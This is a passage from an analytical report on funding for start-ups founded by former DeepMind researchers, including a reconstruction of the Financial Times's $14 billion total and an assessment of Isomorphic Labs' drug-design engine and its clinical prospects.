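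Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in March 2024. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Laskin told CNBC in April 2026 that the company was valued at $25 billion. Etzioni had listed it at $8 billion, from an earlier round. The valuation therefore roughly tripled before Reflection released its first model, so investors were not responding to that model's sales.

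Laskin had warned that reaching the most advanced capabilities would take time. On 4 October, *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race* (Olson, 2026) reported that Reflection's first model would probably trail the best American systems but compete with the leading Chinese open ones. Reflection unveiled Beam the next day. In the company's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that its maker had replaced in August.

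Reflection trained Beam in two months on several thousand processors and released its weights on 16 October, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. Beam has about 500 billion weights, but scored close to models four times its size on some tests. The founders showed that they could build a competitive model outside Google, though not one that led the field.

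Reflection still has to show that it can make money from a model that anyone can download. It plans to sell an "AI factory", a system that an institution could use to build its own AI with private data. It has begun testing the idea with Shinsegae, a South Korean retail group, and has agreements to supply its models to the US Departments of Energy and War.

Reflection has also signed computing deals worth $6.3 billion with SpaceX and $1 billion with the cloud provider Nebius. The total is more than three times the $2.1 billion in funding that Etzioni listed. Reflection may have raised more since, but it will probably need large sales or new investors to meet those commitments, as Axios described.

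### Why the record is weak evidence

These four companies show that former DeepMind researchers can build products customers want, but not that investors have been paying sensible prices. Only Harvey has a recent revenue figure to compare with its valuation, and no investor in Mistral, Harvey or Reflection can be sure of a profit until they sell their shares.

Four companies are also far too few to estimate a success rate. Suppose we count Inflection as a failure and the other three as successes. Even if the four were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

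These start-ups are not a random sample, however. They are well known because they raised a lot of money, and journalists rarely report on small start-ups that close. *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate* cited a Business Insider count of nearly 200 former DeepMind employees who had founded or joined start-ups by 2023. Most of those companies never became famous, and some have probably failed without press coverage.

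The companies are also young. The oldest of the four were founded in 2022, so none has reached the end of the five to seven years that Joshi and colleagues told investors to expect before a commercial signal. Harvey and Mistral found customers sooner, but Ineffable and many of the other neolabs are less than two years old.

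## Which companies and how much money the $14 billion covers

The four views disagree about how large the movement of people and money out of DeepMind is, who benefits from it, whether the ties between rival companies matter, and whether the science will repay the investors. The first question is mostly arithmetic. The Financial Times gave a total of "at least $14bn" without a breakdown, but most of the companies it named have announced how much they raised. Those amounts add up to about $13.2 billion, so the newspaper's total is probably about right. However, under stricter definitions of an alumni company, the total is below $5 billion.

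### The total, company by company

The table covers equity, which is money that investors pay for new shares, up to the day the article appeared.

| Company | Founded | Founders from DeepMind | Equity raised by 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch (one of three founders) | about $3.02 billion |
| Isomorphic Labs | 2021 | Demis Hassabis (spin-out) | $2.70 billion |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (both founders) | $2.13 billion |
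| Inflection AI | 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan (two of three) | $1.53 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | David Silver | $1.11 billion |
| AMI Labs | Winter 2025–26 | Saining Xie (one of several) | $1.03 billion |
| Harvey | 2022 | Gabriel Pereyra (one of two) | over $1.00 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence | 2025 or 2026 | Tim Rocktäschel (one of eight) | $0.65 billion |
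| Cursive | Uncertain | Olivier Hénaff | Uncertain |
| Orbital Materials | 2022 | Jonathan Godwin | Uncertain |
| "Latent Apps" | 2023, if Latent Labs | Simon Kohl, if Latent Labs | Uncertain |
| **Total** | | | **about $13.2 billion** |

The newspaper's "Latent Apps" is probably Latent Labs, a protein-design company that Kohl founded after working on AlphaFold at DeepMind. The total leaves out the last three companies, which would add only $0.3 billion if each had raised $100 million.

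Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in its first external round (Isomorphic Labs, 2025), then $2.1 billion in May 2026. The total excludes Alphabet's earlier funding of the company, because those amounts are not public. Harvey (2026) announced in March that it had raised more than $1 billion in all, so its total is somewhat higher than the table shows. Reflection had raised $130 million by its launch in March 2025 and raised $2 billion that October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025). AMI Labs was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

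Mistral's figure has to be converted from euros and exclude the money it borrowed. Its law firm, Orrick (2026), lists four rounds before May 2026: €105 million, €385 million, €600 million and €1.7 billion. Coverager's *Mistral AI raises €600 million* reports that €132 million of the €600 million was debt. That leaves about €2.66 billion of equity, or roughly $3.0 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

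Inflection AI (2023) put its total funding at $1.525 billion. It also named Hassabis among the investors in its $225 million first round in early 2022, along with Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the musician will.i.am. Hassabis's investment is therefore certain, since the company itself made it public almost three years before the Financial Times article. He invested about a year before DeepMind merged with Google Brain, when Inflection had no product. By the time of the 2023 announcement, the company had released a chatbot. Inflection did not say how much he invested.

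Not all of the $13.2 billion was cash. Inflection's $1.3 billion round combined cash with cloud computing credit, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*, which did not give the split. Some of the money came from Alphabet, which has backed Isomorphic, Ineffable and Recursive, as well as Harvey through GV. The companies have not published how much each investor put in, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the total came from Alphabet.

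### Why reports gave two figures for Recursive

Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, though some press reports put the round at $500 million. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* gives the final figures and explains that the Financial Times had reported more than $500 million in April, before the round was complete. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* gives the same amount and valuation, and GV co-led the round, so its figures should be reliable. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported "over $650m" on 13 May, the same day Chandler published the older $500 million figure.

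In July Recursive signed a $410 million agreement with Amazon's cloud business, which Amazon described as giving the start-up the infrastructure for its research. This is a contract for computing power, which Recursive will presumably pay for, so it should not be added to the money raised. If Recursive pays the full amount, the contract will use up 63% of its $650 million. Ricursive Intelligence, spelled with an "i", is a different company with its own investors.

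### What could explain the missing $0.8 billion

The rebuilt total is about $0.8 billion short of $14 billion. The three companies without figures could account for some of the difference, but companies that the Financial Times did not name could account for all of it. Noah Goodman's company, Humans&, raised $480 million in early 2026, according to Tech.eu. Ricursive Intelligence, some of whose founders also came from DeepMind, had raised $335 million by September, according to Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026). Adding both amounts would bring the total to $14.0 billion.

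That close match may be a coincidence, because including Mistral's debt would fill the gap almost as well. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks to build a data centre near Paris, according to SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026). Together with its debt from 2024, Mistral's borrowing comes to just under $1 billion, which would bring the total to $14.1 billion.

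Debt is the less likely explanation. Dealroom, one of the two databases the Financial Times used, put Mistral's funding at about $2.9 billion around the time of the bank loan, according to Analytics Insight's *Mistral Raises $830 Million in Debt*. That is slightly less than Mistral's equity alone, so Dealroom had apparently left out the debt. The *Mistral AI* page in the Spanish government's start-up database, startups.one.gob.es, lists the €132 million loan but also leaves it out of Mistral's total. PitchBook, the newspaper's other source, may treat debt differently.

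Reflection AI is the largest uncertainty. Doolpa's *Reflection AI Eyes $2.5B Round at $25B Valuation* (2026) reported in March that the company was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion. DefiLlama (2026), a financial data site, lists the round as completed on 11 May at a valuation of $27.5 billion, exactly the post-money figure those terms would have produced. Sacra's *Reflection AI*, a profile by a private-company research firm, does not list the round.

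Laskin said in April that Reflection was worth $25 billion, so investors had probably agreed on a price by then, but they may not have paid yet. If they had paid the $2.5 billion by 11 May, the rebuilt total would be $15.7 billion, and the Financial Times would more likely have written "more than $15bn". Its databases therefore probably did not include the round either. This report excludes the round from its totals until Reflection or one of its investors confirms it.

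### A few companies and a few weeks account for most of it

Mistral, Isomorphic and Reflection raised 60% of the $13.2 billion. Isomorphic and Ineffable announced $3.2 billion in spring 2026, which is about 23% of the newspaper's $14 billion.

The timing is just as uneven. Between 10 March and 13 May 2026, AMI Labs, Harvey, Ineffable, Isomorphic and Recursive announced $5.1 billion in funding, 39% of the rebuilt total. If the Financial Times had counted at the end of February, it would have found roughly $8 billion for the companies it named. The $14 billion is accurate as a running total, but it does not reflect a steady flow of $2–3 billion a year since 2021.

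Such totals go out of date quickly. Chandler's article put funding for European companies with DeepMind founders at "well over $5 billion", but for Isomorphic it counted only the $600 million from 2025, not the $2.1 billion the company had announced the day before. Including that round, the full amount for Recursive and the $1.03 billion for AMI Labs in Paris, the European total was about $8.5 billion.

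### How the definition changes the total

The Financial Times counted any company that former DeepMind researchers founded, apparently even if most of the other founders came from elsewhere. It also included Isomorphic, whose founder had not left DeepMind. Each choice changes the total by billions of dollars.

| Companies included | Equity raised by 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The eight with known totals, plus Humans& and Ricursive | $14.0 billion |
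| The eight with known totals | $13.2 billion |
| The eight, without Isomorphic | $10.5 billion |
| The eight, without those where only one of several founders came from DeepMind | $7.5 billion |
| The eight, without either group | $4.8 billion |

Whether to count Isomorphic depends on the argument. It is a spin-out that Bloomberg still calls Alphabet's, and Keenable excluded it from its own count for that reason. The $10.5 billion total, which leaves it out, is the better figure for arguing that the departures are weakening Google, because money that goes to an Alphabet company is not a loss to Alphabet. Isomorphic has its headquarters in London, so it belongs in a count of what Britain gained. About $4.5 billion, a third of the $14 billion total, went to Isomorphic, Ineffable and Recursive, the three large companies with London roots.

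Excluding companies with only one founder from DeepMind removes Mistral, Harvey, AMI Labs and Recursive. Mistral's other two founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta. Tech.eu and The Decoder link only one of Recursive's eight founders, Rocktäschel, to DeepMind.

This test is too crude to use alone, because it gives every founder equal weight. Mensch runs Mistral, and its first investors backed it partly because of him. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* lists Yann LeCun as chair of AMI Labs, Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive and Xie as chief science officer. By contrast with Mensch's role at Mistral, Xie's was probably not essential to raising money, because LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and ran AI research at Meta. He would probably have raised a great deal without a co-founder from DeepMind.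 The most reasonable figure for companies that depend heavily on former DeepMind staff is the $4.8 billion plus most of Mistral's $3 billion and perhaps Harvey's $1 billion, or between $7 billion and $9 billion.

Comparisons between laboratories have the same problem, because a company with founders from several laboratories can be listed under any one of them. Keenable counted 51 companies founded by people who had left leading AI laboratories, with about $74 billion in disclosed funding, and found that former OpenAI staff had raised the most. But it assigned Recursive to Meta and did not mention DeepMind. Software compiled the whole list from web pages, and Keenable warns that it may contain errors. The list is reasonable evidence that DeepMind is not the largest source of well-funded founders, but its exact totals are not reliable.

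### Why Evertrace counted 112

Evertrace's figure of 112 and the Financial Times's "more than a dozen" appeared within about a week of each other. They differ mainly because Evertrace counted people and the newspaper counted companies. Two founders of the same start-up would be counted separately on Evertrace's list.

Press coverage confused the number of people with the number of companies. Tech.eu introduced the 112 as alumni and a few paragraphs later called them "112 new startups". Chandler wrote that former employees had founded 37 start-ups in Britain and the rest of Europe, but 37 is the number of people on the list in that region.

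Evertrace also included people who may not have a company. Of the 112, 38 had started a new company. The other 74, about two-thirds, had moved into a "stealth" role, meaning their public profiles suggested they were working on something unannounced. Tech.eu cautioned that it had not established whether each of these roles was a new start-up. Some of these people may be between jobs or still deciding what to do. If the proportion is the same in Europe, about 13 of the 37 people there have a company that outsiders can identify.

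Evertrace searched public sources, including Britain's company register, patents and research grants. Its customers are investors who want to meet founders early, so it has good reason to accept some false alarms. PitchBook and Dealroom mainly record companies and their funding rounds, so a founder who has raised no money is much less likely to appear in their databases.

Evertrace also interpreted "alumnus" broadly. Of the founders Tech.eu names, Guanming Wang, Arhaan Shaikh and Abdul Raheem Nazir had been interns, and Angelos Chionis had been a consultant. Ann-Kristin Balve, co-founder of the German defence company Omnisent, had received a scholarship from DeepMind, according to Tech.eu, though Chandler describes her as a former DeepMind researcher.

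Evertrace was strict in other ways. It left out Wojciech Czarnecki because he had joined Ineffable as an employee, not a founder. He would have qualified under the same rule in September, when Ineffable gave him the title of co-founder.

The two counts also cover different periods. Evertrace's covers 18 months according to Tech.eu, but 12 months, or since the second quarter of 2025, according to Chandler. Both periods are too short to include the founding of Isomorphic, Inflection, Harvey, Mistral or Reflection, which together raised 79% of the $13.2 billion. Evertrace therefore counted the people who had recently tried to start something, while the Financial Times added up the money that successful fundraisers had collected since 2021.

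Both numbers can be right, but Evertrace's is a poor measure of how much money the startups raised. Omnisent raised $3 million in its first round, according to Chandler, and Ineffable's seed round was more than 360 times as large. The list is better evidence of variety, since 42 of the 112 people were working mainly outside core AI, in fields such as health, robotics and finance.

### Money raised since May 2026

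Several alumni companies have completed large rounds since the Financial Times article.

| Company | Announced | New equity |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI | 4 June | $0.40 billion |
| Mistral | 8 September | about $3.49 billion |
| Harvey | 9 September | $0.55 billion |
| Embo | 23 November | $0.11 billion |
| Discovery Loop | 2 December | $1.20 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $5.7 billion** |

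These rounds and the $14.0 billion that includes Humans& and Ricursive add up to about $19.7 billion as of early December 2026. This total is a minimum because it excludes small companies and unannounced rounds.

Mistral raised €3 billion ($3.49 billion at the exchange rate in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft it was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. If it gets there, its valuation will be about 24 times that revenue, compared with about 39 times for Harvey. Harvey (2026) announced its $550 million round a day after Mistral's.

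The two robotics companies are newer. Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, both former research scientists at Google DeepMind, founded Embo, which is building AI to control humanoid robots (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*). Pete Florence, who co-founded Generalist AI in 2024, also worked at Google DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reported Generalist's $400 million round. The company had raised money before that round, so it could also be one of those the Financial Times counted without naming.

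Discovery Loop is the hardest to classify because three of its four founders, including Jeff Dean, came from the Google side of the 2023 merger. The fourth, Oriol Vinyals, had worked at DeepMind for years before the merger and led AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft II. Discovery Loop therefore counts toward the total only under the looser rule that also includes Mistral and AMI Labs. Without it, the December total would be $18.5 billion.

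In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that more than 200 individuals invested in Discovery Loop alongside the venture firms and Alphabet. He names seven of them, including LeCun, who chairs AMI Labs. Hassabis is not one of the seven. The company had 43 people when it announced the round, so it had raised about $28 million per person.

Two more companies may soon add to the total. In September, Emulate was discussing a round of up to $700 million, which it does not appear to have completed. Dina noted that the Financial Times put its pre-money valuation at $3.7 billion and Bloomberg at $3 billion. Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, left DeepMind in the summer and launched Metis Reasoning in London in October. Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, reported that Graepel was raising a large round but gave no amount.

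Fundraising has slowed since the spring. The alumni companies announced $5.7 billion in funding in the 28 weeks after the Financial Times article, compared with $5.1 billion in the nine weeks up to 13 May. Mistral, which was already three years old and had paying customers, raised 61% of the $5.7 billion.

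## Isomorphic Labs and the test of AI drug design

Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design medicines. It had raised $7.7 billion by December 2026. The success of that investment will depend mainly on how the company's drugs perform in patients, and it has not yet announced a trial in people.

### The company's origins and funding

Hassabis is still chief executive of Isomorphic, which he founded within Alphabet in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Colin Murdoch, a DeepMind executive who helped devise the company and became its president, gave practical reasons for keeping it separate from DeepMind. Designing drugs takes chemists, pharmacologists and biologists, and DeepMind had no career ladder for them, Pratty reports. Max Jaderberg, previously Isomorphic's chief AI officer, took over as president in January 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2025).

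Thrive Capital led the company's first two outside rounds, which raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026. The other investors in the May round were Alphabet, its investment funds GV and CapitalG, Abu Dhabi's MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. Hassabis called the round "a massive vote of confidence" from international investors, but three of the seven were Alphabet and its own funds.

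Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it would spend the $2.1 billion on its IsoDDE drug design engine, on moving its drug candidates towards trials, and on hiring scientists, engineers and clinical staff. It did not say how much would go to each.

Six months later it raised another $5 billion. Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the November round, and all the existing investors took part. Isomorphic Labs (2026) listed new uses for the money, including models of how diseases work and the staff and systems to run clinical trials. The company did not disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported about $50 billion during the talks, according to The Next Web's *Isomorphic Labs in talks to raise $5bn at a $50bn valuation* (2026).

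The total of about $19.7 billion for all alumni companies by early December omits the $5 billion. Including it brings the total to about $24.7 billion, or $17.0 billion without Isomorphic. It also increases the amount the companies raised in the 28 weeks after the Financial Times article from about $5.7 billion to about $10.7 billion.

*AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) described Isomorphic's two rounds as the largest in biotechnology that year. The second round came during a selloff of technology stocks, so general enthusiasm for AI does not fully explain it.

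### How the design engine works

Most medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. A small molecule such as aspirin usually fits into a pocket in the protein's surface. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of the protein alone, from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind released in 2024, could also predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together.

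AlphaFold 3 was much less accurate on structures unlike those in its training data. This is a serious weakness for drug designers, because many of the proteins they most want to target have such structures. A predicted structure also provides only some of the information a designer needs. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs introduced IsoDDE, a set of models meant to provide more of it.

A drug designer needs to know where on a protein a molecule could attach. IsoDDE ranks possible sites using only the protein's amino acid sequence. Some pockets are "cryptic": they open only when a molecule binds, so they don't appear in images of the protein on its own. In one test on the protein cereblon, IsoDDE found both the familiar pocket where thalidomide attaches and a cryptic pocket that scientists had recently discovered. The familiar pocket was probably in IsoDDE's training data, so finding the cryptic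 one is more impressive.

The molecule's exact position in the pocket also matters because it shows chemists which parts of the molecule to change. Predicting the position is difficult when the protein changes shape to fit the molecule. Isomorphic published several examples in which IsoDDE predicted such a change correctly, even for proteins unlike those it had trained on.

A molecule can fit a protein's pocket well and still bind too weakly to be useful. Chemists can estimate binding strength with free-energy perturbation (FEP), a physics-based simulation, but it requires a lot of computing and a carefully prepared experimental structure of the protein. IsoDDE estimates binding strength faster and without an experimental structure. Chemists can then use the estimates to decide which molecules are worth making.

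The body must also absorb the drug, carry it to the right place and not break it down too quickly, and the drug must not harm the patient. Isomorphic's published tests cover none of this. Its November announcement mentioned "optimal drug-like properties" but gave no measurements. In 2026, Isomorphic told a parliamentary committee in written evidence that new laboratory methods "could one day" make it possible to predict toxicity by computer at the start of a project.

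### What the published tests found

Isomorphic Labs reported its results in a 27-page document, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The figures below come from Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

| Task | Test set | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding pockets (score out of 1) | Structures newer than the training data | 0.75 | 0.51 (P2Rank) |
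| Finding cryptic pockets (score out of 1) | Part of the same set | 0.17 | 0.10 (P2Rank) |
| Positioning a small molecule | Runs N' Poses, least familiar structures | 50% correct | 23.3% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Positioning a small molecule | FoldBench | 76.0% correct | 64.9% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Positioning an antibody | 334 new antibody–target pairs | 39% highly accurate | 17% (AlphaFold 3), 2% (Boltz-2) |
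| Positioning an antibody | FoldBench | 75.6% correct | 47.9% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Binding strength (correlation) | FEP+ 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 (FEP+) |
| Binding strength (correlation) | OpenFE | 0.73 | 0.72 (FEP+) |
| Binding strength (correlation) | CASP16 | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best method) |

P2Rank and Boltz-2 are open-source programs, and FEP+ is a widely used version of the physics simulation. Antibodies are large proteins that bind to a chosen target, and many modern medicines are based on them. IsoDDE positioned more antibodies accurately when Isomorphic allowed more attempts, and its score on the 334 pairs rose from 39% to 59% with 1,000 starting points.

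The most important result is probably on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that measures how well a model handles unfamiliar pockets and molecules. On the hardest cases, IsoDDE was right about twice as often as AlphaFold 3, but it was wrong half the time. It was also poor at finding cryptic pockets, although it did better than P2Rank.

The results for binding strength are more mixed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the laboratory measurements. IsoDDE did clearly better than the physics simulation on one set and almost the same on another. Even a tie would be useful, because IsoDDE is much faster. CASP16 was a blind contest, but it took place in 2024, so Isomorphic probably ran IsoDDE on it after the organisers had released the answers.

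### What outsiders cannot check

DeepMind described its AlphaFold systems in detail in journals and gave other researchers access to them, but Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE private. Outside scientists can run other programs on the public benchmarks and compare the scores, but they cannot try IsoDDE on a protein they choose or check how closely the test cases resembled its training data.

The reaction was nevertheless favourable. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. AlQuraishi develops open-source alternatives to AlphaFold and has no obvious reason to flatter a rival. But he was judging results Isomorphic had chosen to publish, and he said outsiders knew nothing of the details.

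Scientists disagree about where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structural data, so outsiders could not tell how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, thought that private data had not been essential, because his own team was making gains with public data. Competitors may catch up quickly if Corso is right, but if the improvement depended on private data, Isomorphic's agreements with drug companies are more valuable than the fees alone suggest.

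Jaderberg said that Isomorphic uses different versions of IsoDDE in its work with partners, some of which use other data. The published scores therefore may not describe the systems its chemists use. Isomorphic's laboratory results on drug candidates are also private. Jaderberg wrote in September, "Our hypothesis has been proven", but the company had published no preclinical data that would let other scientists judge the claim.

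### What drug companies have paid

Isomorphic's agreements with drug companies are a better commercial test than its funding rounds, because the partners have their own chemists and can compare Isomorphic's designs with theirs. It signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024 and with Johnson & Johnson in January 2026.

Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million, according to BioSpace. Lilly also promised up to $1.7 billion more and Novartis up to $1.2 billion, but only if the work reaches agreed milestones. Press reports often add these amounts together and describe the deals as worth billions, but Isomorphic was certain to receive only $82.5 million, less than 3% of the combined maximum.

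Isomorphic will probably never receive most of the conditional money, because most drug projects fail. The deals show that Lilly and Novartis, both experienced buyers, found the technology worth trying at a price they could easily afford. The small upfront payments are not a sign that they doubted it, because such payments are normal in this kind of deal.

A fourth partner, the American company Merck (known as MSD outside North America), joined two days after the November funding round. It wants small molecules that act on a cancer target the companies did not name. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that Isomorphic will supply the designs, while Merck will supply data and handle preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026)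 mentions an upfront payment, milestone payments and royalties but gives no amounts.

This division of labour saves Isomorphic the cost of trials, but it leaves Merck in charge of the stages at which most drugs fail. Isomorphic also has its own candidates for cancer and immune diseases, and it needs so much money partly because it will have to pay for their trials itself.

### Whether any trial has begun

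By early December 2026, Isomorphic had not announced that anyone had received one of its drugs, and it had changed the expected date of its first trial more than once.

In 2025 Hassabis told Bloomberg that clinical trials would begin by the end of that year. He later said he had meant preclinical work, which is done in cells and animals, and that this had started. In July Murdoch told Fortune (2025) that human trials were the next big milestone and the company was preparing for them. In January 2026 Hassabis gave a new date for the trials, the end of 2026.

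When Isomorphic raised its $2.1 billion in May, it had not named a drug candidate. On 2 November Jaderberg said all its drug work was still preclinical and the company was in its "first innings". Two weeks later Hassabis would not repeat the end-of-year target or give another. He said the applications to regulators were on track and he would have more to announce in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn from Sequoia and Greenoaks for AI drug design* (2026).

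A first trial in December is therefore still possible but looks unlikely. A delay of about a year is weak evidence about whether the drugs will work, since regulators and manufacturing problems delay many first trials. But it does give investors some reason to be cautious about the company's timetable.

Isomorphic now has more than 20 programmes under way. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wants a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year", including biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies. The company has not said how many of the programmes are close to a trial.

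### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Other companies have already taken AI-designed drugs into trials. The early record is promising on safety but unclear on whether the drugs work.

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials. The success rates in this table cover all kinds of drugs and come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

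| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | About 25–30% |

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI drugs have entered trials, and that those that have tend to do better than conventional drugs in phase 1. The advantage might not last into later phases. That pattern would make sense if AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and act predictably in the body, but no better than people at choosing which protein to target, because phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and phase 2 is often the first real test of whether acting on that protein treats the disease.

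Some AI drug candidates have clearly failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug got no further than an early trial. The AIAIAI.FYI tracker also mentions one AI candidate that its developer dropped in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2a.

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, which the FDA expects to decide on early in 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-designed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do. FDA approval of zasocitinib would be weak evidence for IsoDDE, which works differently.

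### The sceptics' case and Isomorphic's reply

Sceptics accept that computers are getting better at designing molecules but think design was never the main obstacle. Most drugs fail because they are unsafe or do not help patients. A molecule can bind perfectly to a protein that has little to do with the disease. Dubach argued in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that the lack of any approved AI drug should temper the headlines about Isomorphic.

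Some people in the industry expect slow progress for similar reasons. In a December MIT Technology Review article, as summarised by Newsroom America, Pfizer's Chris Boshoff described AI as spreading quietly through drug development rather than transforming it overnight. Ben Zercher, an analyst at PitchBook, told BioSpace that investors had spent two years pushing AI drug companies to show results for specific diseases. He thought Isomorphic had avoided this pressure because of Alphabet's support and a "DeepMind halo". His remark fits the view that investors are paying for reputations.

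Isomorphic replies first that AI would save time. It told Parliament that the industry takes six years on average to find a target and a candidate drug, and that AI could cut this to months. Bilodeau puts the whole process at up to 15 years. If it took 15 and AI cut the first six years to six months, the process would be more than a third shorter. That would be a large gain, so the sceptics are wrong to treat design as a minor step. But patients would still wait about nine and a half years, and faster design does not make a drug more likely to work.

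The company also hopes to fail less often. It cited research showing that drugs are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials when human genetic evidence supports their targets, and asked the government to link Britain's genetic, cellular and clinical records. Better data should help researchers choose better targets, which addresses the sceptics' main point. However, any drug company can use genetic evidence, so it gives Isomorphic an advantage only if its models learn more from the data than competitors' models do.

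Isomorphic also wants regulators to change, and has proposed a national commission to decide how they should treat computer predictions of binding and toxicity in applications to start a trial. Sequoia Capital likewise concluded in *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, an interview with Jaderberg, that the industry must rethink how AI-designed molecules move through trials. Britain has already shortened some steps, and since April 2026 its regulator has offered a 14-day assessment for phase 1 trials.

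Faster paperwork does not change how long doctors must observe patients or how many patients a trial needs. If Isomorphic and its partners put 200 new drugs a year into trials, about 46 would reach phase 3 at the FDA's usual rates, and those phase 3 trials alone would need 14,000 to 140,000 people. Finding enough patients could become a bigger problem than designing molecules if Hassabis achieves his aim of hundreds of drugs a year.

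### The chance of at least one approval

Isomorphic's best protection against failure is its many programmes. Rebecca Paul, its head of drug design, said that 90% of compounds that enter trials fail, according to preipomedia in *The Breakdown*. If the company takes ten drugs into trials, each with an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval is about 65%.

The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

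| Assumption about the ten programmes | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|
| Each has a 20% chance | 89% |
| Each has a 10% chance | 65% |
| Each has a 6.5% chance | 49% |
| Each has a 5% chance | 40% |

The 6.5% comes from multiplying the FDA's rates for the three phases, which gives 6–7% even before the final review. The 5% row applies if only half of the programmes reach a trial and each of those has a 10% chance. It may be the most realistic row for Isomorphic, because all its programmes are still preclinical.

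The programmes also all rely on IsoDDE, so the same mistake could affect all of them. Having more programmes therefore protects the company much less than it would if they were independent. Suppose there is an even chance that IsoDDE has a flaw that ruins every drug, and that otherwise each drug has a 20% chance of approval. Each drug's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one approval falls from 65% to 45%.

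One approval would show that IsoDDE can help produce a medicine, but not that it works better than older methods, because a conventional company with ten average drugs in trials would also have a 65% chance of at least one approval. Three approvals out of ten would be much stronger evidence. A company with the average success rate of 10% would get at least three only 7% of the time, whereas a company with a 20% success rate would do so 32% of the time.

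Investors will have to wait years for such evidence. The FDA's typical trial lengths total about two to seven years, not counting the gaps between phases or the final review. If Isomorphic's first trial starts in 2027, its first approval will probably come in the 2030s, although regulators sometimes approve cancer drugs on earlier evidence. Phase 2 results could arrive before 2030 and would be the first good sign of whether the company's drugs help patients.

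## Ineffable Intelligence and learning without human data

Ineffable Intelligence aims to build an AI system that learns entirely from its own experience, without studying anything people have written. This approach has a strong record in games and a much weaker one elsewhere. Ineffable faces no test comparable to the clinical trials that will eventually show whether Isomorphic's drugs work.

### How the company was formed

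George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, registered the company in November 2025. Silver still worked for Google DeepMind then, though he was on sabbatical in the months before he left. Silver became a director of Ineffable on 16 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Rose gave up his controlling interest a month later and resigned as a director in July. A company spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get started, and that Silver did not consider him a co-founder.

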